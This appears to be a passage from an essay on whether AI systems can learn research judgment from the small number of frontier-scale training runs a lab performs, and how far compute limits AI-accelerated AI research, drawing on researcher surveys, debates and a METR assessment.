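Each trained model gives one equation with 37 unknowns, so a learner with no other information would need at least 37 runs with different combinations of the innovations to work out what each one contributed. The 13 models that OpenAI reported on wouldn't be enough, even if they had differed only in which innovations they used. Small runs provide estimates of most of the effects, and the large run shows whether the total came out as predicted. If it didn't, the lab still has to guess which estimate was wrong.

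GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was an expensive result that people could interpret in several ways. Many people were disappointed by it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The release strengthened doubts inside AI companies about whether larger runs were worth it. But the same result could have meant that the training text was wrong for coding, or that the model needed more post-training. According to Cotra and colleagues, the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. It was therefore a mistake to conclude from GPT-4.5 that pretraining could bring little further improvement.

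Labs also have little reason to train the option they rejected. Once a lab has chosen recipe A for its next model, training recipe B at the same size would cost another $135 million and would probably produce a worse product. Without that second run, the lab learns how good A is but not how much better or worse B would have been, which is what someone choosing between recipes needs to know.

Secrecy also limits which outcomes outsiders can learn from. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing even the error figures gives competitors a clearer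 view of the company. Those figures wouldn't teach an outsider much about taste, because they give the result of each run without the decisions behind it.

### Whether the shortage favors people

If a lab has trained 13 base models, its most experienced researcher has seen at most 13 outcomes there, and a model trained on the lab's records also has at most 13 to learn from. AI can learn from far more small runs than a person can, but it loses that advantage at frontier scale. This weakens the argument that AI will surpass researchers by learning from more outcomes, because with equal numbers, a system that learns less from each one will stay behind. A system that starts with a better prior or learns more from each run could still judge better from the same 13 outcomes.

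A large run also produces thousands of measurements before it ends, such as the prediction error at regular intervals and scores on various tests. How much these add depends on the question. Suppose a lab records 5,000 measurements and any two from the same run have a correlation of 0.9 as evidence about whether the recipe was a good choice. By the formula for effective sample size, they are worth

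5,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent observations. For questions about running the training itself, such as what usually comes before a sudden jump in error, the same measurements could be worth hundreds.

Intermediate measurements can also make an outcome cheaper. A lab that has predicted the whole error curve from small runs can tell early whether the large run is following it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that labs can use pretraining error to forecast how strong a model will be. If a tenth of a run is enough to expose a bad recipe, the lab spends $13.5 million instead of $135 million to find out, though it would miss any effect that appears only late in training or afterward.

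An AI system could collect far more full-size outcomes about post-training than about pretraining, because a company can post-train the same base model several times. These runs can greatly affect capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The lessons from post-training may not carry over to pretraining, since Epoch AI points out that different kinds of training turn computing into capability at different rates. More post-training runs also wouldn't show whether to change the design of the base model.

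The strongest reply is that an AI system could study every run inside a company, while each employee saw only a few. Someone who worked closely on three of the 13 base models has less than a quarter of the experience in the full record. On a learning curve with β = 0.35, the AI's extra experience would offset a k about 1.7 times the employee's, and with β = 0.1, a k about 1.2 times the employee's. This gives the AI a modest advantage over one employee and a much smaller one over the whole team that made the decision.

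The system might learn more from the company's middle-sized runs. A thousand runs of 10^23 operations cost as much as one run of 10^26, and extrapolating from them to that scale means a thousandfold jump, instead of a millionfold jump from runs of 10^20. From thousands of these runs and the few large ones, the system could learn which kinds of trend tend to continue. A person could in principle learn the same thing, but from far fewer examples, because few employees could follow thousands of runs in detail. It's still unclear how much this would help, because the system could check its extrapolations against only a handful of large runs.

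### What researchers say about computing as the limit

Even an AI system with excellent taste would need computing power to test its choices. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every employee doing the company's research, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of them said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. They guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, despite 900 times as much thinking.

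They disagreed about how much better choices of experiments could help. One argued that many people are already excellent at selecting experiments, that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get, and that past experiments are little help in choosing what direction to take next. If so, a complete archive of a lab's runs would be less useful than it sounds. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the imagined workforce might pick more of those. One also raised the possibility that AI systems could read the entire research literature and quickly spread ideas across the field. These five people came from Forethought's own network, so they are not a representative sample, and they were speaking before models could do much research.

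Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had the same disagreement in November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they differed mainly over whether better AI systems could use a fixed pool of computing and roughly fixed real data so much more efficiently that they set off a long chain of further improvements. He thought the evidence too weak to put more than 10% to 20% on this happening within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and expected weaknesses such as learning slowly from data to disappear fairly soon once AI had automated research. If Kokotajlo is right, the shortage of large outcomes would matter less over time, because later systems would learn more from each one.

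Two months earlier, Patel had asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might *not* have transformed the world by 2036. Their answers, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), therefore describe what could go wrong and aren't forecasts. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, answered that progress gets held up wherever models have worse judgment or can't check their own work well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

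Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a possible future where AI masters everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap remains between those environments and the real world. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization. If he's wrong, a system could become very good at choosing small experiments but stay mediocre at deciding what to put in a large run. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, noted that many people expect huge numbers of parallel AI researchers to outweigh every other bottleneck, even if each is only slightly better than the best human. He thought the question was how far today's training recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

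The evidence from inside a lab is more encouraging for AI. According to Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its heavy use of AI. So computing limits haven't stopped AI from speeding up research. But much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. And in a well-scoped task, someone has already decided what to do, so the finding is weak evidence about whether AI is good at deciding what goes into a frontier-scale run.

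Patel thinks that solving well-scoped problems will achieve a lot in AI research. Labs mainly care whether a change works, and AI systems have recently made many discoveries in mathematics by searching persistently and connecting ideas from different areas. The comparison with mathematics is fair for changes whose value shows up in small runs, where a test may cost a few hundred dollars. It is much weaker for a method that only helps at 10^26 operations. An AI can fail thousands of times before it finds a proof, but no lab could afford thousands of training runs at $135 million each.
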